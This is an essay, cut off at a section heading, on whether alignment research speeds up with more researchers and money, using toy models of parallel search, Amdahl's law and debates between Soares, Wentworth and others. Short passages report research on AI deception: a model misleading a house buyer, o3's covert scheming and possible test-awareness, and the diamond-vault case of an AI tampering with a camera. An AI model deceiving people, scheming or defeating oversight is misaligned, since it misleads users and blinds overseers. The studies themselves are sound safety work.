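# Can AI alignment research be scaled? More researchers, deeper ideas, and the evidence on each

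## What it means to scale alignment research

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the web page of an international research fund, describes the aim as AI systems that "reliably act as we intend them to, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Scaling this research means putting more money, staff and computing power into it and getting correspondingly more progress. People in the field disagree about whether that works, partly because alignment research includes several kinds of work, and some benefit much more than others from extra people.

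### A house sale and a diamond vault

Some alignment research is incremental, meaning that it reduces a known fault in existing systems. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) worked on deception in conversation. In one task, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, and a second model plays the buyer. The researchers fix the true features of the house in advance, then compare the buyer's beliefs with those features before and after the conversation. If the house has no garage and the buyer ends up surer that it has one, the seller's deception score goes up. This measure, which they call belief misalignment, matched the ratings of 20 human annotators better than the older measures they tried.

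Next they trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for misleading the buyer. It scored 0.11 on belief misalignment, 77.6% lower than the 0.49 scored by the standard instruction-following version. The trained model was also somewhat worse at selling, with a task score of 0.40 against 0.53, though both scores had a wide spread.

Gains of this kind vary widely. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes teaching the company's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acts. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests, though OpenAI warns that the model may have become better at recognising a test. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a much smaller change, with one model deceiving in 21% of cases before training for honesty and 17–18% after.

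Conceptual work is quite different. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, uses a thought experiment rather than a trained model. In it, an AI system operates the locks and other devices of a building that guards a diamond. The system considers long sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera also produces video that looks good. To predict that video correctly, the system must somewhere represent the swap or the tampering. The research problem is how to train it to report this "latent" knowledge, meaning facts that the system represents but the camera does not show.

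An obvious remedy is to train a question-answering part, the "reporter", on easy cases where people are certain what happened, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues showed why this may fail by describing two reporters:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the system has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

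The two give the same answers on every easy case, so training doesn't favor either. They differ only in the one case that matters, when a person can't detect the tampering.

The vault also differs from the house sale in that nobody has a record of the true answers. Abdulhai and colleagues could penalise a misleading seller because they had written down the true features of the house themselves.

### Breadth and depth

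Alignment research grows in breadth when more researchers, projects or AI agents work on it in parallel. It grows in depth when new concepts, definitions, theories or problem statements improve understanding and change what others work on. A dozen new teams repeating the house-sale experiment with other models and training methods would add breadth. The vault report added depth, and the evidence is how other people used it.

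Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, list work on parts of the 2021 problem, including benchmarks and attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They define the problem formally, using a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the AI's decisions and for the score it gets in training. A fact that the developers cannot observe has no arrow leading directly to the score, because they cannot reward an answer they cannot check. From this they prove that no training method that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals, or methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) responds to the 2021 problem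 by proposing a system that uses one language for the facts it has observed and the facts it has inferred, so that people can ask about both, though this covers only the knowledge the system can put into words.

So one problem statement gave work to people who had no part in writing it, and in that sense depth produces breadth.

Experiments can also depend on new ideas. The house-sale experiment needed a new definition of deception before anyone could reduce what it measured. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, likewise had to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken rather than dishonest. They then found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. New people may also bring ideas that existing researchers would not have had. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a grant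 to the UK AI Security Institute's fund, gives as one reason for funding outside teams that independent work "can expand the space of ideas". The institute similarly expects breakthroughs to need ideas and tools from several disciplines. Both funders were explaining why they expected this approach to help, and they wrote before the projects had reported results.

Researchers disagree about how much existing work counts as alignment research. *PSA*, a forum post from mid-2026, claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Its authors later called the title unnecessarily provocative. One commenter conceded that far more investment had gone into incremental improvements than into methods meant to work at any level of capability, but called it a "huge mistake" to conclude that the incremental work does not help. Another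 set out the opposing case that anyone whose goal is to fix current systems will drift towards methods that succeed only because those systems are weak.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether alignment research can scale usually combines three questions: whether more funding can increase the number of researchers, whether more researchers produce more results, and whether more results lead to a solution sooner.

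A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A foundation with plenty of money may find few people able to choose a promising direction and lead a team along it. A programme may hire fifty newcomers and use up the time of the senior people who have to supervise them. Even if hiring and supervision both go well, the newcomers may write fifty sound papers on deception in cases where someone already knows the right answer, without making progress on the vault problem. Much of the disagreement about scaling comes from people answering different questions. When a funder points to a growing list of good projects, the list is evidence about hiring and output, and a critic may accept every item on it while maintaining that the central problem is no nearer to a solution.

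Whether more results bring a solution sooner also depends on what counts as a solution. In the comments on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one reader distinguished a full theory of alignment from a "craft" that is good enough for the next generation of systems. If each generation can help align the next, the craft only has to stay ahead of the technology, and every reliable technique for reducing deception is direct progress. But if the techniques stop working once systems become too capable for humans to check, even a large number of them may contribute little. Experiments cannot yet settle which is right, because the systems in question do not exist.

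### Work that can be shared and work that has to wait

Painting ten rooms is parallel work because people can do the parts at the same time, so ten painters can finish in the time one painter needs for a single room. Applying two coats of paint is serial work because each step must wait for the one before. The second coat has to wait until the first is dry, and more painters do not make it dry faster. A commenter on Soares's post used an older illustration, that nine pregnant women cannot produce a baby in one month. The serial time of a chain of steps is the time it takes however many people are available.

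Alignment research includes both work that can be done in parallel and work that must be done in sequence. Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models on four tasks, and eight separate teams could have taken a model each. But someone had to state the vault problem before anyone could define it formally, and the impossibility proof needed the formal definition. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it difficult. Friedl and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still lacked a precise formal framework for it. Perhaps the steps needed that long, or perhaps too few people tried and a larger field would have reached the theorem in 2023. We can't tell from the dates alone, which is one reason the history of a single idea is weak evidence about scaling.

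In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares proposes as a rule of thumb that more people can share work the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, and that work is more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. He also doubts that research leaders "stack", his word for combining so that a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. A commenter on the post added that once somebody has invented a framework, many engineers can probably work within it in parallel. On that view, the value of another hundred researchers depends on whether they arrive before or after the framework is invented.

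### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term central to the debate over whether the field is ready for many more researchers. It comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his sense, a paradigm is a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such achievement, and its members do not yet agree on the central problems, the methods or the standards of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that such a field has little opportunity for collective progress because the competing schools spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals.

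Kuhn's best example is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another treated the two as equally fundamental, and a third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Many people were collecting facts, but without a theory they could not tell which ones mattered. Nearly all the early writers left out the fact that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked mechanical. Then Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors produced a theory that covered nearly all the known effects. After that, researchers stopped restating their foundations in every book, built special equipment and studied selected questions in far more detail.

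Kuhn's account suggests that adding people before Franklin was useful, even though the rival schools were inefficient. Members of the fluid school tried to bottle the fluid, which led them to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. At least two investigators developed it independently. Franklin's explanation of the jar won his theory its following and ended the rivalry between the schools.

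It is uncertain how well the label fits alignment. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, notes that the field lacks agreed concepts and methods but does have an agreed cluster of problems. That is more common ground than Kuhn's electricians had. The label can also support arguments both against and for expanding the field. If newcomers share no foundations with existing researchers, they cannot easily build on one another's work, and hiring them adds less than it would in a mature science. But if nobody knows which school will turn out to be right, funding more schools makes it more likely that one of them is.

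Some researchers doubt that the field needs a paradigm before it can make progress. One commenter on *PSA* argued that nearly every major science since the eighteenth century grew by trial and error with only a narrow understanding, and that deep theory came later. Others offered general relativity as a counterexample, because Einstein built it from abstract principles years before most of the experiments that confirmed it. Another reply was that trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and with a superintelligent system they might not.

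### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Two changes have made this a practical matter. First, many people in the field expect much more money, and funders will have to choose between larger programmes and a few people with unusual ideas. Second, AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out long tasks, can now do part of the research. They provide a very large supply of labour for parallel work, but it is less clear whether they can shorten the serial part. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists many ways in which handing the work to AI could fail, but still concludes that people should try extremely hard to make it succeed.

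No single kind of evidence on scaling answers all three questions. Theoretical arguments and simple models show what would have to be true for extra researchers to help, but not whether it is true. Statistics from other sciences show how output and the pace of new ideas changed as those fields grew, though alignment may not resemble them. Counts and surveys of the alignment field are mainly evidence about hiring. They can show whether funding has led to more staff and what researchers think is holding them back. Case reports from training programmes, and from organisations set up to produce deeper ideas, describe what became of particular people and projects, but rarely cover what the same people would have done otherwise. Experiments with AI agents come closest to a controlled test, because the experimenter can change the number of agents while keeping the problem fixed, but they require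 a problem whose answer someone can score.

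## Whether more researchers shorten the work: arguments and simple models

Much of the theoretical case against scaling comes from a short 2023 post in which Nate Soares explains why he doubts that alignment researchers "stack", so that four times as many people would finish four times as fast. He is mainly talking about research leads, who can choose a promising direction and guide others along it. He accepts that other staff help, within limits.

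### Why leads might not combine

Soares begins by observing that capable newcomers with a vision of their own set off in a direction nobody else is following. For example, he says that Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Paul Christiano's research programmes gain nothing from each other, that adding John Wentworth speeds up neither of them, and that Vanessa Kosoy's work overlaps with none of the others'.

A lead can still get help from people who take over the practical side and, occasionally, from one or two who see the subject the same way. Soares guesses that this support might make a lead about twice as fast. He has also tried a few ways of getting several leads to work in the same direction, so that the work takes much less time. These attempts failed, but he says someone else might succeed.

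Soares attributes this to the enormous range of possible approaches. Most people need an intuition to follow in order to make progress, and two people's intuitions will rarely start them close together. He thinks this is healthy, because many fields grew when individuals pursued their own ideas and later generations followed whoever had found something. It worries him only because it takes so long.

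This is weak evidence, because it is one participant's impression of five research programmes and the twofold figure is a guess. Soares doesn't describe his attempts to combine leads, so readers cannot judge how good those attempts were.

### Thirty years for everyone

Soares illustrates the consequence with what he calls a "crappy toy model". In it, every lead's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study along that particular path. The work takes 30 years whether one lead starts today or a hundred do. A lead who starts ten years from now finishes ten years after them, too late to make a difference.

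In this model, ninety-nine extra leads save no time, but if a research partner and good administration double one lead's speed, the 30 years become 15. Soares doesn't say so explicitly, but his figures imply that a funder who wants an early answer should fund support for the existing leads before looking for new ones.

He doesn't think the model is realistic. Paths differ in length, so adding people should shorten the expected time at least a little, though "not necessarily very much, and not linearly". How much adding people helps depends on how the lengths vary.

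### Adding luck

A commenter under the post suggested replacing the fixed 30 years with an exponential distribution, under which the chance of success in the next month is the same however long the search has lasted. Together, n people searching independently succeed at n times the rate, so the expected wait for the first success falls from 30 years to 30/n. Four leads would need seven and a half years on average, the same as if they had divided a single project perfectly. If this is right, whether leads stack doesn't affect the expected timetable.

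An exponential distribution has no minimum, so somebody might solve the problem in the first week, and with a hundred leads the expected time is under four months. But real research takes some minimum time however lucky people are, because they have to learn the background, build tools and wait for results. It is therefore more reasonable to split the 30 years into a fixed 15 years, which every path requires, and a random part that averages 15.

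The formula for this case appears in work on computer programs that search at random. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, wrote x₀ for the fixed part and 1/λ for the average of the random part. The first of n independent searches then finishes after an expected time of

x₀ + 1/(nλ)

which here is 15 + 15/n years. The table compares this with the two extremes.

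| Number of leads | Expected years if all 30 are fixed | If 15 are fixed and 15 random | If all 30 are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 30 | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 30 | 15.15 | 0.3 |

If half the time is fixed, adding a second lead saves seven and a half years, but going from 16 leads to 100 saves less than ten months. No number of leads can cut the total time by more than half. Soares's toy model and the commenter's reply are opposite extremes of the same formula, and they differ in how much of the time is fixed.

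A funder may care less about the average time than about a deadline. Suppose that very powerful AI arrives in 20 years and a solution after that is useless. With half the time fixed, one lead has a 28% chance of finishing by then, four have a 74% chance, and sixteen are almost certain to succeed. If the deadline comes after 14 years, no number of leads can meet it. Extra leads therefore help most when the deadline falls a little after the minimum time, but nobody knows either one.

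All of this assumes that every path eventually works. One reader thought it more likely that most current directions lead almost nowhere, and that nobody can tell until someone checks. Suppose each path has an independent one-in-ten chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 10% with a single lead, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. In this case, extra leads raise the chance of finding any solution, which may matter more than finding one sooner. Soares seems to accept this, since he hopes that at least one of the leads is pursuing something promising.

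Computer scientists can measure the fixed part directly because they can run the same search many times. Truchet and colleagues timed a program on three standard problems and used the formula to predict how many copies running at once would perform. The predictions matched the actual results well up to about 100 processors and were off by about 20% beyond that, up to 256.

Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet (2013), in *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction*, tested two programs on the satisfiability problem, which is to find true and false values that make a long logical formula true. They ran each program 500 times on one processor, fitted a curve to the times to predict the speedup from running many copies at once, and checked their predictions on up to 384 processors. On one formula, the program CCASAT took 382 seconds on average and 132 at its fastest,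 so even 500 copies running at once would produce an answer only about three times sooner. On another formula, the program Sparrow averaged 1,028 seconds but once finished in under seven, which implies a speedup of about 150 times.

So the benefit from parallel search can be small or enormous, even among problems of the same general type. The researchers measured it by running each search hundreds of times, which can't be done for alignment research because its history can't be rerun.

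### Dividing a single project

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described a different situation in 1967. In his case the workers share one job, of which a fraction p can be divided among them and the rest cannot. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n workers as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If one person would need 30 years and half of the work can be divided, a team of n people needs 15 + 15/n years. These are the figures in the middle column of the table.

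The two formulas give the same result for different reasons. Under Amdahl's law, sixteen people split 15 years of work into pieces of about eleven months, and every piece goes into the finished product. In the search model, each of the sixteen works on the whole problem, fifteen never finish, and all the time saved comes from the quickest one getting lucky. The search also uses 255 person-years, compared with 30 for the divided project if the helpers join only for the half that can be divided.

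Dividing a project and searching for a solution also require different people. People who divide a project have to share concepts and rely on one another's pieces, which Soares says leads do not do. People who search need to think differently from each other, because two leads with the same habits of mind on the same path are hardly better than one. Extra leads might therefore bring the solution forward by years even if Soares is entirely right that leads do not stack.

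Soares's second toy model, which readers discuss in the comments under *A note about differential technological development*, divides alignment research into short and long pieces. The research takes 1,000 person-years in total. Of these, 900 are in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, and the other 100 are in four long pieces that each take at least 25 years. Forty capable people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the short ones. Adding more people would not shorten this. In a version Soares considers more realistic, only a tenth of researchers do the job correctly, and only half the time. The short pieces then need 720 people instead of 36, but the research still takes 25 years.

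Soares used this model to argue about the pace of AI development. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if the same research completes all 900 years of divisible work.

Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works, had made a similar argument in 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (FAI stands for "friendly AI"). He expected safe AI to need a long sequence of insights, whereas people could build unsafe AI by cobbling together many separate pieces and using a lot of computing power. Faster economic growth would then favor unsafe AI, because it speeds up work that can easily be divided. This argument requires alignment to be more serial than AI development, not just partly serial.

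Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger jobs. If a project would take one person 30 years and 15 of those years are serial, sixteen people could finish it less than twice as fast. But if they spent the full 30 years on a bigger version with the same 15 serial years, they could do 8.5 times as much work as one person. In alignment, the extra work might be tests of more systems in more situations. People who value incremental work have a reason to want these tests, but the tests wouldn't shorten the serial half.

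### A better best idea

Another reply to Soares concerns the quality of ideas. In many areas, a few items are far better or bigger than the rest, and a Pareto distribution describes this pattern. If the quality of ideas follows this pattern and the poorest idea has quality 1, the share of ideas with quality above x is 1/xᵃ, where a is called the tail index. Outstanding ideas are more common when the index is lower. The share of ideas at least ten times as good as the poorest is one in 100 when a = 2 and about one in 13 when a = 1.1.

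The best of n ideas will be roughly at the quality level that one idea in n exceeds. Setting 1/xᵃ equal to 1/n gives that level as x = n^(1/a). The physicist Mark Newman's review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same growth rate more carefully. The index a must be above 1 for the average quality to be finite. Having four times as many people doubles the quality of the best idea when a = 2 and multiplies it by about 3.5 when a = 1.1. A commenter who simulated a heavy-tailed case found that the best idea improved almost in proportion to the number of people, as expected with an index close to 1.

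No one knows which index applies to alignment. The figures in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* imply an index of about 2 for citations of scientific papers and 1.1 for the wealth of the richest Americans. Citations seem the closer comparison, though they measure attention as well as quality. Newman warns that a power law is only one of several curves that can fit very uneven data.

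The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. If quality instead followed a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of four ideas would score about 115 on average, and the best of sixteen about 126. Going from four people to sixteen would then improve the best idea by only about 10%, which is a much weaker case for growth.

Even if the tail is heavy, adding researchers doesn't shorten the minimum time needed to develop an idea. A larger field can produce a better best idea, but if every idea needs 15 years of development, the best of sixteen still pays off after 15 years at the earliest. The commenter who ran the simulation agreed with Soares on this point.

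A better idea might also take less time to develop. The fixed part would then differ from path to path, and a field with more leads would be more likely to include somebody on a short path. One respondent argued roughly this, saying that many new approaches have a decent chance of succeeding in well under 30 years. But that is a separate claim, and a heavy tail in quality doesn't establish it. Einstein's idea about gravity was exceptionally good, and it still took him eight years to turn it into general relativity.

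### Faster researchers

The models so far vary the number of researchers but not their speed. AI systems could change both. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay, describes a scenario in which 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers run at ten times normal speed.

In the model with 15 fixed years, the 10,000 copies alone would reduce the expected time from 30 years to 15 years and about 13 hours. The tenfold speed alone would reduce it to three years, and the two together would reduce it to 18 months. Speed helps more because it shortens both the fixed part and the random part.

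*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post, makes a similar point about people. If productivity rises, each researcher gets more done in a working life, so one person can do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and no successor has to learn the subject from scratch. By this reasoning, economic growth eases the serial limit.

But a researcher who thinks ten times faster may still have to wait for an experiment. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that some of the computations in training an AI model can't start until earlier ones finish. More computing power allows more training runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Waiting for training runs would slow a study of deception in trained models far more than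 an attempt to define the problem in the diamond vault.

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, also doubts that copies of one AI system would search independently, since they currently share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If so, 10,000 copies might explore only a few more ideas than a handful of different people would.

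Trammell argues more broadly that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work usefully, do it at the same time and combine the results. If two teams produce the same paper, the field gains only one paper. He calls whatever makes the dividing and combining possible "parallelization technology", which includes systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. The models economists normally use don't include this limit on how much extra researchers can help.

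For human research, Trammell thinks the shortage of researchers has usually mattered more. This judgement is about technology in general, but it gives some support to the case for a larger alignment field. The ceiling may also change. The forum thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asks readers for ways to divide up the deep theoretical work Soares has in mind, and admits that this could seem impossible.

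### The subject or the people

Soares blames the failure to combine on the breadth of the subject. Some of his readers partly blame the researchers. One agreed that the subject was the main cause but thought the culture of the field's online forums made things worse. The commenter said that people there enjoy inventing their own formalisms and other users reward them for it, whereas an academic journal will reject a paper that ignores existing work. For example, the commenter claimed that the field's understanding of agents could have advanced several years faster if it had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has a mathematical theory of how living things predict and act.

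If that is even partly right, some of the problem is fairly easy to fix. Funders and editors could require new proposals to start from earlier ones. However, nobody in the discussion showed that this practice had worked in alignment, and academic fields with strict standards also have rival schools.

Another reader thought that Soares had given up too early, since good researchers aren't necessarily good managers and should expect to fail many times at something that professional managers find hard. The reader also objected to the four-to-one test itself, because large projects never scale that way. A million people wouldn't build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people would. This objection seems fair, because a field in which four leads needed half as much time as one would fail Soares's test, yet a funder would still have good reason to hire them.

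Readers also argued from history, without settling much. One recalled that efforts to put many brilliant people on one problem had been very successful. Successes are easier to remember, however, and someone replied with a list of large programmes that had disappointed, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American National Aero-Space Plane, neither of which had looked foolish at the start.

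Some commenters accepted Soares's description but did not share his concern. They argued that it makes sense for people to spread out while nobody knows which approach will work. Once one direction does better than the others, researchers will move to it and stacking will begin. On this view, a lack of stacking in 2023 is normal for a young field, as rival schools were in the study of electricity before Franklin.

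Early work can help later researchers even when it fails. A newcomer can read why an obvious approach broke down instead of spending two years finding out. In the model's terms, the first leads shorten the fixed part for everyone after them. Soares himself suspects something similar, that the workable paths may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier researchers.

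That is an argument for funding many directions now, but it also implies waiting, because a second generation can't learn from the first until the first has produced something. One reader estimated that a young field needs 20 to 30 years before newcomers develop serious criticisms of its founders, and couldn't think of a case where anyone had sped this up. AI systems that do research might be an exception, if a new system can absorb the whole literature before it starts work.

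### Which premises could be tested

Most of the disagreement is about facts: what the minimum time is, how much of the work people can divide, how much new leads differ in the paths they choose, and how heavy the tail of quality is. One reader asked Soares whether anybody had tried to estimate the serial share of the hours that alignment needs, but nobody in that discussion offered a figure.

Some data on how long hard problems take comes from mathematics. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and resolved. The share still open closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. If all the problems had shared a long minimum time to solve, the curve would have started flat, so the close fit supports the commenter's proposal of an exponential distribution.

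This evidence is weak. Conjectures vary widely in difficulty, and each could have its own minimum time to solve, which pooling them would hide. Bergal also warns that the sample is biased, since people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. And because the dates come from a world with only as many mathematicians as were working at the time, we can't tell from them how much time more mathematicians would have saved.

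AI has also made such records a poor guide to the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, twice found that GPT 5.6 Pro solved on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. How long a problem takes evidently depends on who or what is working on it. However, Gowers's problems were already stated exactly, and much of the difficulty in alignment is finding an exact statement of the problem.

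Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far research can be done in parallel, and proposes an experiment to find the limit. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work for the same length of time on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. The limit would be the group size beyond which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and better coordination tools might raise it. The time is fixed because progress also slows as a problem gets harder, and the experiment has to separate that slowdown from the effect of adding agents.

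A second method, from the paper behind Trammell's report, is to examine past improvements to the same task. If two improvements work independently, people could have found them at the same time, but if one works only on top of the other, it had to come second. A historian could do the same for alignment by tracing which earlier results each important result needed. One of Soares's readers suggested something similar but wasn't sure how to choose the important discoveries.

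Simpler observations would help with the other premises. One commenter pointed out that in a crowded field even very productive researchers keep finding that somebody has already examined their idea, and guessed, as an outsider, that alignment had not reached that stage. A survey of research leads could measure how often this happens to them. To learn whether habit is the reason leads don't combine their efforts, a funder could pay several pairs of them to spend two years on one shared agenda and compare the results with those of similar leads working alone. A dozen pairs would provide more evidence than Soares had, although the judges would need a way to compare progress on different questions.

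The premise about the tail of quality is the hardest to check, because someone has to grade the ideas, and grades for the conceptual part of alignment may not be reliable for decades. Soares's advice to put serial work first has a related difficulty. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observed that the advice works only if somebody can tell in advance which research is serial, and people may need the results of the parallel research to find that out.

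## Whether money reaches the work that matters: arguments about selection

A funder who takes Soares's advice has to recognise important research before it has succeeded. In medicine, trials eventually show whether a drug works. Sceptics argue that the hard part of alignment has no such test, so new money would go mostly to work that is easy to judge. People who favour expanding the field reply that hardly anyone has seriously tried the hard part yet.

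### How a field drifts towards easy problems

John Wentworth, one of the research leads Soares named, describes this drift in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He calls it "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on the diamond vault problem, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could in principle be the right ones, but Bob would stay and Alice would leave whether or not they were.

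A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of the first group leave, compared with 20% of the second. After two years, 2 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. If a funder pays for ten times as many newcomers, the figures become 20 and 320. Drift alone therefore makes growth wasteful, but growth still puts ten times as many people on the hard problems. To argue that growth would achieve nothing, a sceptic also has to show that the 320 people on easy problems hinder the 20 on hard ones.

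Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third researcher, Carol, notices that tampering with the camera removes the feedback she would normally rely on. She wonders whether she could do without accurate feedback, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the simpler version is still useful progress, or that future AI systems will deal with the rest.

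Wentworth's explanation is hard to test, because someone with good reasons for choosing an easier problem would say the same things. He admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they will find it unfair. One reviewer of the post argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer added that most work in many fields is poor, and that a few people do good work anyway. A more favorable reviewer found the explanations insightful but thought that researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

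A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague gives an example of selection. In early 2023 the group discussed ways to get much more out of existing language models, such as giving them space to write down their reasoning. Its members thought these ideas would speed up AI development, so they wrote nothing about them and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents. According to this member, the group got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has grown since the start of 2026. The account is plausible, but a funder can't easily reward restraint, since anyone can claim to have held back a good idea.

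### Cancer research and the missing signal

In a forum exchange about government funding, somebody asked Wentworth what would happen if alignment received $100 billion a year. He compared this to cancer research, which politicians have funded heavily and where a smaller share of clinical trials succeed than in other areas of medicine. He thought it plausible that cutting cancer funding to a tenth would bring the success rate back to normal and leave the real benefits roughly unchanged.

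The success rate is weak evidence for this. Cancer may be harder to treat, and researchers with more money can afford to test riskier ideas. A field with a lower success rate can also find more treatments that work. If it runs ten times as many trials at a third of the success rate, it finds more than three times as many.

Wentworth's more important point about cancer research is that it has made steady progress despite the waste, because clinical trials eventually separate good work from bad. Alignment has no comparable test, so he expects that projects only nominally related to the problem would quickly grow to more than 90% of alignment research. The people running them would then set the field's standards and advise on its grants.

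He illustrates the result with a folk tale. A farmer makes a leprechaun show him which tree its gold is under, ties a ribbon round the tree and goes home for a shovel. He comes back to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest. Wentworth thinks a flood of poor research would similarly stop good researchers from finding each other. If he is right, the 320 do hinder the 20. He also thinks newcomers would learn from the poor work, and officials who consulted an expert would usually get bad advice.

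Wentworth is less certain about the size of the harm. He is confident only that the benefit would be at least ten times smaller than you would expect from the budget. He was unsure whether the money would do good or harm overall until he considered that it might also speed up AI development, which led him to expect harm.

Readers offered counterexamples. Machine learning is a huge field with a lot of public money, and it makes good progress while its leading conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. France has many secure, publicly funded posts in pure mathematics and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. But people in both fields can check the work, by measuring how well a new machine-learning method performs or by checking a proof. In alignment, a paper's mathematics can be correct and still not describe any real AI system.

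Another reader hoped that a solution to alignment would be easier to check than to find. That is true of many problems but not all. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

Some alignment problems have good feedback. Anthropic notes that many failures already have public benchmarks, such as MASK for honesty, whereas the vault problem is hard to supervise. Wentworth answers that feedback is worst where the danger is greatest, because people hardly need research to stop the dangers they can see coming. That goes too far, because everyone could see that language models deceive people, and Abdulhai and colleagues still had to invent a way to measure the deception and a training method to reduce it.

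A narrower version of his argument, which suggests spending money on different work rather than spending less, is more convincing. AI companies already have a commercial reason to fix faults that customers and politicians notice, so a charity that pays for the same fixes may only bring them forward a little. The charity could instead pay for years of thought about problems that nobody can yet demonstrate. One reader noted that the companies now share less and that outside groups often can't train large models, which further limits what outside money can do for current systems.

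### Buying experts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) argues that funders would not get good alignment work by paying large sums to people famous for solving hard problems in other fields, which they might try if ordinary recruits drift towards easy ones. He reasons that these experts became famous in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad, and may do less well without that help. They probably don't know where the real difficulties in alignment are, and the funders could not tell whether their work was any good. He has slightly more hope for large rewards paid after someone has done good work. Such prizes give the funder more time to judge, but someone still has to be able to recognise good work.

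Wentworth is more optimistic about outsiders. He says people with roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist often see ways to approach the core problems, while typical science undergraduates see none. He blames the field's shallow work mainly on recruitment through university clubs. He would encourage the physicists to form their own community so that they don't pick up the existing field's habits.

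The two positions are compatible, since Yudkowsky warns against paying for reputation and Wentworth looks for technical depth. But Wentworth's evidence is his impression of the people he has met, particularly at ILIAD, a theory conference. One of ILIAD's organisers shared some of his concerns but called his blanket dismissal of other research silly. Nobody has compared the later work of physicists with that of other recruits, and doing so would require judges whom both sides trust.

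### The case for growth

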